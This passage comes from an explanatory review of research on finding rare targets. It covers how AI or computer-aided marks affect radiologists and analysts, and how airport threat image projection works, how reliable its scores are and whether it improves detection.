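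But people also tend to follow machines too readily. Warden and colleagues gave 56 people headsets to help them find an object among 48 in a room. For some, the headset indicated the wrong object 17% of the time. The most helpful cue, an arrow pointing at the object, was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong. Research on alarms that are nearly always false shows both problems to some degree.

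### Machines that mark images instead of removing them

A direct test of how a filter affects reviewers would compare the total number of targets found when the same people search a stream of images with and without one. Experiments that did this with rare targets are hard to find. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that shape the low-prevalence effect, but their meta-analysis did not test either. The closest experiments showed people every image and added a machine's advice.

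Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, a trial registration, describes a series of such experiments. People judged whether arrays of coloured shapes were "bad", a stand-in for a medical diagnosis. After each answer, a simulated AI signalled any disagreement, and the person could change the answer. People did better with the AI than without it when half of the arrays were bad, but significantly worse with it when only 10% were.

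When bad arrays are rare, the AI is much less reliable at catching the ones a person has missed. The registration gives the AI a d′ of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.5, so it flags about 73% of bad arrays and 5% of good ones. Suppose a person finds 80% of bad arrays, raises false alarms on 10% of good ones, and makes mistakes independently of the AI. If the AI flagged an array the person had judged good, the AI would be right about 75% of the time at 50% prevalence, but only about 25% of the time at 10% prevalence. If the AI didn't flag an array the person had judged bad, it would be right more often at the lower prevalence, about 80% of the time instead of 30%.

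If people had ignored the AI, they should have been about as accurate as they were without it. They did worse, so they probably followed some of its bad advice or were distracted by the interruptions. The experiments were small, with about 12 people each, and the explanation for the 10% result in the registration is only a hypothesis. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the project began because AI tools were less useful in practice than theory predicted. The researchers suspected that low prevalence was part of the reason.

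Other experiments used real mammograms with cancers added. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students searched 1,000 images, 100 of which had a cancer. Red boxes marked suspicious areas. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) used 300 images, 30 of which had a cancer, and gave the machine's verdict in a message beside the image.

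Such marks sort the images much as a filter does, except that people still see both piles:

| | Marked images with a cancer | Unmarked images with a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Kunar | 80 of 305 (26%) | 20 of 695 (3%) |
| Patterson and Kunar | 20 of 110 (18%) | 10 of 190 (5%) |

Patterson and Kunar's machine was 67% accurate, correctly classifying two-thirds of the images with a cancer and two-thirds of those without, but 82% of its warnings were false. In Kunar's experiment, 80 of the 305 boxes were on images with a cancer, but 20 of those were in the wrong place, so only 60 boxes (20%) surrounded a cancer.

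People still relied on the boxes. They missed the fewest cancers when a box was in the right place and the most when there was no box. Their criterion was also highest for unmarked images. We would expect this if people treated the unmarked images as a separate set in which cancer was very rare.

People missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. Some of the extra hits may have been accidental, because people only had to say whether the image contained a cancer, not where it was, and may have said "yes" because of the harmless tissue inside the box. The result may therefore not mean that any box made people search the image more thoroughly. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) cites an earlier study with the opposite result, in which marking the wrong place led to twice as many misses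 as marking nothing.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that correct marks reduced misses and that wrong or missing marks increased them. When people searched for a range of masses with marks, there was no low-prevalence effect. That result is an average, and a machine that marks most of the targets can remove the overall effect while making people more likely to miss the ones it doesn't mark.

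Wrong marks also seem to do more harm when targets are rare than when they are common. This finding comes from Kunar's summary of *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), an eye-tracking study in which people searched for a T among Ls.

In a study described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists found 71% of the cancers without AI but only 39% with it. With AI, their eyes also settled on slightly fewer places per second (0.44 compared with 0.47), but that difference seems too small to explain such a large drop. Cancers were far more common in this test than in a clinic, so the study shows that radiologists can rely on AI even when targets aren't rare. If the AI had instead filtered out the mammograms it judged clear, radiologists would have found none of the cancers it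 missed, because they wouldn't have seen those mammograms.

### Making people less dependent on the marks

One remedy is to let people search before they see the machine's advice. Kunar compared showing boxes with the image and letting people ask for them after giving a first answer. People asked for the boxes on 34% of images, and no more often when there was a cancer. When the boxes were optional, people missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Their d′ was about the same in both conditions.

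In a second experiment, everyone gave a first answer and then had to look at the boxes. This reduced misses compared with automatic boxes, especially when the boxes were wrong, and did not increase false alarms. But it may make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on their first search when they knew that the machine's marks would follow. This method also can't work for a filter that removes images, because reviewers have no image to search first.

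Patterson and Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and appeared only as a warning, rather than as a verdict on every image. A "Cancer Absent" label probably gives people more reason to stop looking than no label at all. People still relied on the advice when it was moved from the image to a message beside it, so the attention-grabbing box can't be the only cause.

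Warnings about the machine have had mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a strong warning about the machine's mistakes reduced misses and false alarms when a mark was wrong, without increasing misses when it was right. But people still relied somewhat on the marks, even after being told not to use them. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024) found that people made worse decisions when told how accurate the machine was. One possible reason is that an accuracy figure gives no guidance on what to do. It is also easy to misread when targets are rare, as with the machine that was 67% accurate even though 82% of its warnings were false.

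### Cues on radar images

The experiment closest to military surveillance used radar images of a mobile missile launcher, taken from an aircraft over Florida. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 people looked for the launcher in 180 images, once without help and once with four boxes marking places that an algorithm had picked out. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles. In a third of the images, none of the boxes marked a vehicle.

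People located the launcher 79% of the time with or without the boxes, but the boxes made them more confident. The results varied with what the boxes marked:

| Boxes | Launcher located | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 79% | 5.5 seconds |
| All four wrong | 71% | 8.3 seconds |
| Launcher and one other vehicle marked | 80% | 5.0 seconds |
| All three vehicles marked | 88% | 4.2 seconds |

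See and colleagues concluded that people do worse with an unreliable aid than with none. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the 79% comes from all 180 images and the 71% from only the 60 images on which the algorithm had failed. If those 60 images were also harder for people, performance would have been lower even without the boxes. On open ground, people found the launcher every time when all of the boxes were wrong but only 86% of the time when all three vehicles were marked, which shows how much the sets of images could differ. A fair test would compare performance on the same 60 images with and without the boxes.

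See and colleagues review earlier studies suggesting that false cues can cancel out the benefit of correct ones. In a 1986 study, people picked the right target 67% of the time without help and did no better when the machine produced three false cues per image. They reached 90% with one false cue per image and 93% with none. In a 1980 study, the machine always marked the target, but people did significantly better than without help only when there was a single false cue. They found more than four false cues distracting but were also uneasy when there were very few.

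We can learn little about rare targets from these results. When every image has a target, a machine that always marks it and adds one false cue per image is correct on half of its cues. If only one image in 1,000 has a target, the same machine produces 1,000 false cues for each correct one. An analyst would have to dismiss hundreds of false cues before seeing a correct one, and the radar experiment doesn't show how long anyone would keep checking them.

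Kneusel and Mozer suggest shading an image according to the machine's confidence, instead of drawing boxes around a few places. Shading avoids a sharp division between parts to check and parts to ignore, and they mention satellite imagery as a possible use. They tested the idea by giving 25 people 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits, with darker ink for digits rated more likely to be 2s. Even shading from a weak simulated classifier, with a d′ of 0.75, seemed to help. Halfway through the time limit, people had found 54% of the targets, compared with 49% without shading. Kneusel and Mozer warn that this difference could be due to chance, because they had searched the data for differences like it. Every display also contained ten targets, so people always had a reason to keep looking in the paler areas.

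## How does threat image projection work, and what do its scores show?

Threat image projection (TIP) makes targets more common by adding them, whereas a machine filter does so by removing items that don't contain one. While screeners work, the TIP software places stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. Because the software records every threat it adds, screeners can find out straight away whether they caught one, and airports can work out how many each screener catches.

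Airports use TIP both to make screeners better at finding real threats and to measure how well they search. TIP scores could be a good measure of screeners' performance even if TIP did nothing to improve it.

### From stored image to score

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked at a European airport. Each inserted target, or insert, went through these steps:

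1. As a passenger's bag came through the X-ray machine, the software selected it for an insert.
2. The software picked a stored threat, such as a gun, at random from its library and chose a random place for it in the bag image.
3. It merged the two images, so the gun seemed to be among the passenger's belongings.
4. The screener searched the image without any warning, and pressed a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
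5. The software recorded a hit or a miss and told the screener the result.
6. After a hit, the screener examined the bag again without the insert, because the passenger might have packed a real threat.

If the screener pressed the button when there was no insert, the message showed this. Staff then searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets similar requirements for TIP across the EU. Nothing may reveal an insert in advance. The system must show a message after every hit, every miss and every report on a bag without an insert. After a hit or a miss, the threat and the message stay on the screen until the screener clears them, so screeners can see what they overlooked. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months.

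### Inserting a whole bag

In hold-baggage screening, staff often work out of sight of the luggage, so TIP can show them a complete stored image of a bag with a threat inside instead of adding a threat to a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a library that combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty and also included every bag without the bomb. Any report of a threat in one of these harmless bags was certainly a false alarm, so the airport could measure false alarms as well as hits.

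Whole-bag images also make the test fairer. A projected gun may appear in a nearly empty tray for one screener and behind a laptop for another, but a stored bag is equally hard for everyone. Staff can check stored images beforehand and throw out any that look wrong. Under the EU rules, a screener should not see the same whole-bag image twice within 12 months.

Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw whole-bag images, the two rates correlated at 0.70 after one month. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, who saw projected threats, they correlated at 0.33 after seven months. The difference in images may not fully explain the gap, because the cabin library was so easy that most screeners scored near the maximum.

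Cabin screeners usually sit beside the belt, so they would notice if the bag on the screen was not the one in front of them. This may change, because *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an emerging system in which screeners work in a separate room, where whole-bag images should be feasible.

### How many inserts, and what happens to low scorers

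Airports typically put inserts into 1–4% of bags. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed for 2.9%, or about one bag in 34. Each screener there saw an average of 345 inserts per half-year, which implies about 12,000 bags in that time. At the US rate of roughly three guns per million bags, a screener with that workload would come across a real gun about once every 13 years.

The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for X-ray machines that show a single view and one for machines that show two. At least 600 images in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Every threat appeared in four images taken from different angles, so each library contained about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

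TIP can count towards the training that EU screeners have to repeat, but only with a much larger library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threats, according to the original text of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The screener must also spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Otherwise they need six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months.

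Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports, screeners whose threat image projection hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before they can return to screening. Buser and colleagues add that some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

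### Who makes the rules, and what they keep secret

Some of TIP's early development took place in the United States. In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger still called the technology relatively new. The standard library on the cabin machines they studied was based on material from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated US airport security before the TSA.

The EU's 2015 regulation is still in force, with amendments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* changed how screeners renew their certificates. Since January 2026, they have had to pass a theory test or interview, an image test, and a practical test or work evaluation. A later amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*, covered matters such as explosive detection dogs and airport supplies. Neither amendment changed the technical standards for TIP.

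When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of the EU regulation, and it regulates TIP for cabin baggage under its national security programme. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company, a defence and security contractor, creates the threat items for British libraries, checks the finished images, and analyses the results from UK airports every month for the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* lists the libraries that operators may install.

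Public documents describe how TIP is supposed to work, but not how demanding it is. The EU's published standards don't give an insertion rate or a minimum hit rate, and they leave further requirements to a separate decision, C(2015) 8005. National authorities share classified information about equipment with manufacturers only on a need-to-know basis. In the United States, federal regulations (49 CFR Part 1520) treat TIP's threat images, descriptions of those images and screeners' test scores as sensitive security information.

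This secrecy makes sense, because a smuggler who knew what was in the library could choose an item that wasn't. But it means outside researchers can evaluate TIP only if an airport or government gives them data.

### How many inserts make a reliable score?

Buser and colleagues obtained four years of cabin-baggage data, from July 2015 to June 2019. It contained 1,199,838 inserts seen by 728 screeners.

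They first examined whether the scores were reliable, meaning that a screener would get much the same score on another, equivalent set of inserts. This isn't guaranteed, because chance gives some screeners easier inserts than others. Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

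If reliability is 0.7, then 70% of the variation reflects real differences between screeners and 30% is error.

To estimate how reliable screeners' hit rates were, Buser and colleagues paired each screener's consecutive inserts and randomly split each pair between two groups. They calculated each screener's hit rate in each group, then correlated the two sets of hit rates. They repeated this 10,000 times with new random splits and averaged the correlations.

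That correlation gives the reliability of only half of the inserts. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the reliability of the original test. The formula follows from the definition above because, with k times as many inserts, the real differences between screeners stay the same, but luck averages out and the error variance falls to 1/k of what it was. For example, if 93 inserts give a reliability of 0.7, twice as many should give 1.4/1.7, or 0.82.

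The formula assumes that all inserts measure the same ability and that the errors are independent. TIP might violate both assumptions, because every bag is different and screeners can improve over six months. But the formula's predictions closely matched the reliability that Buser and colleagues measured with 10 to 100 inserts, so airports can use it to calculate how many inserts they need.

The number of inserts needed roughly doubled over the four years. The figures in brackets show the share of screeners who saw too few:

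| Half-year | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2015) | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Fifth (2017) | 112 (16%) | 191 (21%) | 429 (50%) |
| Eighth (2019) | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |

A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups, so researchers can use TIP to study working conditions, for example. In a four-month field study that Buser (2023) summarises, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to check many images per minute.

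For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. In the last half-year, fewer than one in five screeners saw enough inserts for their scores to reach 0.8.

If the pass mark were 80%, a screener who catches 84% of inserts in the long run would fail a set of 100 about 11% of the time by chance. With 345 inserts, the risk would fall to about 2%. An airport that tests hundreds of screeners on 100 inserts each would therefore send a fair number of competent people for retraining.

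### Rising scores and familiar images

Reliability fell because hit rates rose. After the fifth half-year, the average hit rate was at least 90%, and more and more screeners scored close to the maximum. The random error in each score shrank, but the real differences between screeners shrank even faster, so it became harder to tell screeners apart by their scores.

Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the inserts. Few screeners could probably have memorised the exact pictures, because the library figures imply that an average screener would see any one image only about once every three years. But that screener would see one of the four views of the same object more than once a year, which makes recognition more plausible. Some screeners also saw far more inserts than average.

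An airport could check whether familiarity explains the higher scores by comparing screeners' scores on new images with their scores on old images of similar difficulty. If it does, screeners should do worse on the new images.

Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This would restore the differences between screeners' scores but also make the test harder, so scores could fall even if nobody's performance had changed. The airport would need to keep some images unchanged and compare scores on those alone to follow a trend over several years.

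### Do high scorers find real objects?

Reliable scores could still measure something other than the ability to find real threats, such as skill at spotting artificial guns. Buser and colleagues therefore compared TIP scores with the results of about 1,190 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items past screeners. The analysis included only items hidden in cabin bags. For each test, the researchers used the screener's hit rate on inserts from the six months before and after it.

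Screeners passed 79% of the tests, and those with higher TIP hit rates passed more often. The odds of passing rose by a factor of 1.48 for each standard deviation in hit rate. Starting from a 79% pass rate at the average hit rate, that works out to a pass rate of about 85% one standard deviation above the average and 72% one standard deviation below it.

Test difficulty made a much bigger difference. In the statistical model, a screener with an average TIP score who faced a hidden gun at one of the checkpoints would pass about 82% of the easiest tests but 35% of the hardest. But the airport's staff reviewed each difficulty rating after they knew the result, so they may have judged some tests to be hard partly because the screener had failed.

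The model did not include the date of each test. If screeners improved at both tasks over the four years, part of the link with TIP scores would reflect that general improvement rather than differences between individuals. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one dataset and none in another.

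However, covert tests are a crude measure of individual ability. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' analysis took only two or three each on average, so luck strongly affected their results. That would tend to make any link with TIP scores look weaker than it is. It seems reasonable to use TIP to roughly rank screeners who work with the same machines and library, if each has seen enough inserts.

Screeners at this airport caught a larger share of inserts than of the auditors' items, so a TIP score of 90% can't be taken as a 90% chance of catching a real threat. Even the 79% pass rate depends on the airport's choice of items and hiding places, and a real attacker might choose differently.

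### Unrealistic inserts and easy bags

The hit rate may be higher for inserts partly because some look artificial. X-ray images show overlapping objects through one another, so the software has to adjust a threat's colour and brightness to match whatever it overlaps. It may also put the threat somewhere physically impossible.

Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 inserts from their own airport, then adjusted the results to represent all the inserts there. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a threat at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. They judged that 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems.

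Even so, the screeners rated only 14% of the inserts as artificial overall. They may have noticed some of the flaws only when the researchers asked about them. They may have overlooked others because they rarely see real bombs and can't be sure what colour one should be.

The problem was mostly with loose items in trays. When the software added a threat to a tray of shoes, jackets or keys, screeners found a flaw or an unlikely scenario 65% of the time, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

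If screeners learn to look for such flaws, they might get good TIP scores while missing real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much the flaws help. They had 83 other screeners search the same images, with and without the threat, among ordinary bag images. Screeners found threats at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often. Only about one insert in six had this flaw, so removing it would lower the airport's overall hit rate only from about 88% to 87%.

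Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2025) suggest that a screener has to notice the threat before noticing that it goes through a shoe, whereas an odd angle can attract attention straight away. The researchers did not add or remove the flaws experimentally, so these estimates depend on their assumptions about which features of an image influence which others.

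Easy bags inflate the score much more than flawed images do. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out inserts in uncluttered bags and trays, the hit rate was about ten points lower. A terrorist would presumably try to hide a bomb in a cluttered bag, so better graphics alone would not make TIP scores match performance on real threats.

The software could instead favour bags of medium or high complexity, which would make inserts harder to spot and more realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) advise against excluding simple bags and trays entirely, because screeners might learn that these never contain an insert and stop checking them carefully.

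### Hits without false alarms

Like any hit rate, a TIP score rises when screeners report threats more readily, even if they are no better at telling threats from harmless bags. Two screeners could both catch 88% of inserts while one stops 5% of harmless bags (a d′ of about 2.8) and the other stops 20% (about 2.0).

TIP for cabin baggage can't show this difference. If a screener presses the button when there is no insert, the system records the same result whether the bag contains a real gun or nothing suspicious. Screeners also stop bags that break other rules, such as bags with too much liquid or a laptop left inside. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the estimated rate of button presses without an insert ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners. The system that Buser and colleagues studied provided only total counts.

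Hofer and Schwaninger suggest keeping a separate record of the real threats that staff find. The airport could add these to the hits and subtract them from the reports made when no artificial threat was inserted. It would also have to separate out the bags that screeners stopped for liquids and laptops. Buser (2023) points out that the usual formula for d′ may be unsuitable too, because the evidence seems to vary more among bags with threats than among harmless bags. An alternative measure allows the bell curves for the two kinds of bag to have different widths.

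The lack of false-alarm data also makes the comparison with covert tests harder to interpret. A screener who stops a lot of bags will catch more inserts and pass more covert tests without being any better at recognising threats, so the link between the two might partly reflect how cautious screeners are. If their pay or job depends on the score, screeners also have a reason to stop more bags. This would raise their scores, but the added inconvenience to passengers would go unrecorded.

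### Mistaking "no insert" for "no threat"

When a screener reports a real gun, TIP displays a message saying that there was no insert. This should alarm the screener, because it means the suspicious object is really in the bag. But nearly every weapon the screener has seen at work was an insert. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who encounters threats only through TIP may wrongly take the message to mean that the bag is safe.

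The screener described earlier reports 90% of bags with a target and 10% of those without. When this screener reports a bag and the message rules out an insert, the bag is still about nine times as likely as an average bag to contain a real gun. At the US rate, that is only about one chance in 35,000, so a screener who routinely let such bags through could do so for years without learning it was a mistake.

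One safeguard is to require a further search of every bag that a screener reports, as the airport studied by Buser and colleagues did. They also recommend frequent covert tests, because these give screeners experience of a real object that remains in the bag after TIP indicates that there was no insert. Covert tests can also check hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP doesn't cover.

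## Do inserted targets help people find the real ones?

In laboratory studies, people usually find a larger share of the real targets when experimenters mix in artificial ones, at least if the two look alike. They often raise more false alarms too. There is much less evidence that threat image projection (TIP) improves detection at airports.

### Forty artificial faults

Psychologists tried the idea on inspection work long before airports adopted it. In an experiment that Wilkinson published in 1964, people had an hour to find eight real faults, and they found only 40% of them. Wilkinson then tested what happened with 40 artificial faults added:

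| Artificial faults | Feedback on them | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Identical to the real ones | Full | 90% |
| Identical to the real ones | Reduced | 72% |
| Different from the real ones | Full | 62% |
| Identical to the real ones | None | 47% |

The inserts made faults six times as common, but this helped little without feedback. The rise from 40% to 47% amounts to about half a fault per person. Inserts that looked different from the real faults helped, but less than half as much as inserts that looked identical to them.

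These percentages don't show whether people became better at recognising faults or just reported more things as faults. By the time Murrell published a reappraisal of artificial signals in 1975, vigilance researchers had adopted signal detection theory, which separates the two. Suppose people had wrongly reported one good item in 1,000 before Wilkinson added the inserts. If their hit rate had risen from 40% to 90% only because they became more willing to report faults, their false-alarm rate would have risen to about 6%. A smaller rise in false alarms would mean that they had also become better at recognising faults.

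Like inspectors, sonar operators aren't told what they have missed. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) ran four experiments in which they added artificial signals to a sonar watch and gave people feedback on their performance. People detected targets much faster, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on. They also spent more time looking at the display. A fifth experiment, with trained operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar system, confirmed the benefit.

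Mackie and colleagues found that the higher signal rate alone could not explain the improvement, which agrees with Wilkinson's result for inserts without feedback. People became more willing to report a target, but they also detected targets more efficiently. False alarms rose modestly, and people quickly recognised most of them as mistakes. The main measure was how fast people detected a target. Speed matters more for an approaching submarine than for a bag that stays on the screen until the screener decides, so we can't infer from these results how many more guns a screener would find.

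### Bursts of common targets

Wolfe and colleagues revived the idea for baggage search in 2007, when they interrupted a search for rare weapons with short bursts in which weapons were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the design. Volunteers practised on 300 simulated X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 more without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. Ten times during this search, they got a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a weapon, with feedback on each answer.

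The volunteers did not miss a larger share of the weapons in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, so the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But they raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same. The bursts seem to have kept the volunteers' criterion where it would be if weapons were common.

In 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on five sets of simulated bags. Half of the bags in the fourth set contained a threat, compared with at most 5% in the other sets. The screeners also got full feedback in the fourth set. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because the sets came in a fixed order, practice may explain part of that improvement.

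Evans, Tambouret and colleagues used bursts in 2011 with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in both of these studies with professionals, the bursts made people more liberal and also increased their sensitivity (d′). The paper suggests that bursts raise sensitivity only where rarity had lowered it, as happened with these cells and bags but not with the images in the 2007 experiment.

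The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. At five bags a minute, a screener searches three dozen bags in about seven minutes, and a burst of 40 takes eight. A checkpoint that relied on bursts would therefore have to spend about as much time on practice bags as on passengers' bags. The 2007 volunteers searched about 100 ordinary bags for each burst and still did well on average, but that average could include a decline between bursts.

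### Inserts spread through the search

TIP avoids this problem by spreading its inserts through the whole working day. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in the first of its four experiments.

In this experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in displays of 12 letters. Each student searched 250 ordinary displays without inserts and 250 with them, in random order. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on those. For about half of the students, the inserts came as one burst of 50 displays, half of which contained a T. For the others, the inserts were 50 displays that all contained a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. After each insert, students saw a message stating whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T.

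Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and neither was detectably better than the other. Students also took longer to answer "no target" with inserts (2.99 seconds compared with 2.76), which is consistent with a more thorough search. They raised very few false alarms with or without inserts.

Becker and colleagues took this as a sign that inserts improved sensitivity, though they had too few false alarms to calculate d′. A T is easy to tell from an L once a person looks straight at it, so even a much looser criterion would produce few false alarms. The absence of extra false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the criterion stayed the same.

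Results are less favourable for harder targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports two experiments modelled on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The experimenters tested whether it would be better to have only one first reader per image and use the time saved for inserts. Real targets appeared in 4% of ordinary images. Adding about 71 inserts per 100 ordinary images raised the prevalence for first readers to 44%.

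In the first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. The experimenters estimated odds of about nine to one that the hit rate was higher with inserts than with double reading, and six to one that the false-alarm rate was higher too. The odds that d′ had improved were only about three to one. In the second experiment, the target was a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour, which was harder to tell from the background. The hit rate probably rose again, but the false-alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ showed no sign of improvement. The experimenters advised against a clinical trial.

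That advice makes sense for mammography, where each false alarm means recalling a healthy woman. But the experiments compared inserts with double reading, which is supposed to catch more targets than single reading. The hit rate with inserts was at least as high, even though each real image got half as many first readings. The samples were also small, with seven pairs of first readers in each experiment.

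The experimenters told these readers that they had added the inserts to make targets more common. The readers therefore knew that real targets were as rare as before, yet they still became more willing to report a target. This matters for TIP because screeners know that nearly all the weapons they see are artificial, and knowing this doesn't seem to prevent the shift in criterion.

More false alarms also mean more bag searches at airports. US screeners examine about 2 billion carry-on bags a year, so a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would add about 20 million searches.

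### Do inserts have to look like the real target?

An airport can't insert every object a terrorist might bring, so TIP would be most useful if practice with one kind of threat helped screeners find others. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether it does.

The 160 students in the analysis looked for either of two targets, a T or an O. The other letters were Ls, which resemble a T, and Qs, which resemble an O. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers scattered 50 inserts among those displays and varied how many inserts showed each target.

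The next table gives the size of the gain in detection in standard deviations, where zero means no gain. The middle column shows how common each target became once the inserts are counted:

| Share of inserts showing this target | Share of all displays containing it | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

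Students found more of a target when more of the inserts showed it, and they got no benefit for a target that the inserts never showed. The small drop for that target could be chance. (The figure for 50% looks slightly too high for the pattern, perhaps because it averages each student's results for both targets, which makes it less noisy.)

Inserting one kind of target also makes the other kind rarer, so the target that never appeared in an insert fell from 10% of displays to 7.5%. This drop could have cancelled out a small general benefit from inserts, so the experiment doesn't rule out transfer from one target to another.

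The third experiment used eye tracking to find out why the benefit was so specific. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. One of these letters appeared in 80% of the inserts and the other in 20%. With inserts, the students' hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The extra hits came mainly from students looking at targets they would otherwise have overlooked. Students never looked at the target in 17.8% of target displays without inserts and 12.5% with inserts. When they did look at a target, they failed to recognise it about as often with inserts as without. They also didn't search more of the display before giving up, looking at about 17 letters either way.

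Instead, the inserts changed where students looked first, by guiding their attention more strongly towards the target the inserts usually showed. When most inserts showed an O, students' eyes went to Qs more than to Ls for about the first 12 places they looked.

The eye-tracking result explains how students in the second experiment could search for longer without finding more of the other target. They may have spent the extra time on letters that resembled the target used in the inserts. However, the third experiment is weaker evidence that the benefit is specific to one target, because detection of the less common insert also improved, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

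Real weapons vary much more than letters do, so the benefit of inserting targets depends a lot on what screeners learn to look for. Inserting a few hundred guns may help them find all guns if they learn to look for anything gun-like, but it would help less with unfamiliar guns if they learn only particular outlines.

Some of the evidence favours the broader kind of learning. The 2007 bursts worked even though they showed different guns and knives from those in the ordinary bags. Wolfe and colleagues also tried adding a common target to a search for a rare one, without bursts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed fewer examples of a rare tool when another tool was common. But adding a water bottle to 44% of the bags did nothing for a gun that appeared in 1%. (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* doesn't count these common targets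 as a success.)

Other evidence suggests that the learning is narrower. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 young adults learned to find knives in X-ray images of bags. They improved with practice, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of different sizes. The sample was small, and the study tested training, not prevalence. Still, TIP is partly training, and if practice does not carry over to knives of another size, it may not carry over to a new type of bomb, which is a much bigger change.

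Becker and colleagues think a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might make people search for weapons in general, since other research has found that categories can guide attention. They also note that their two targets had almost no features in common, which makes transfer as hard as possible. Wilkinson's results fit a middle position, because the artificial faults that looked different still raised detection from 40% to 62%.

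### Is feedback necessary?

Wilkinson's inserts had almost no effect without feedback. Becker and colleagues got a different result in their fourth experiment, which repeated the search for a T or an O with 81 students. Some of the students got feedback on the inserts. For the others, the inserts were indistinguishable from ordinary displays.

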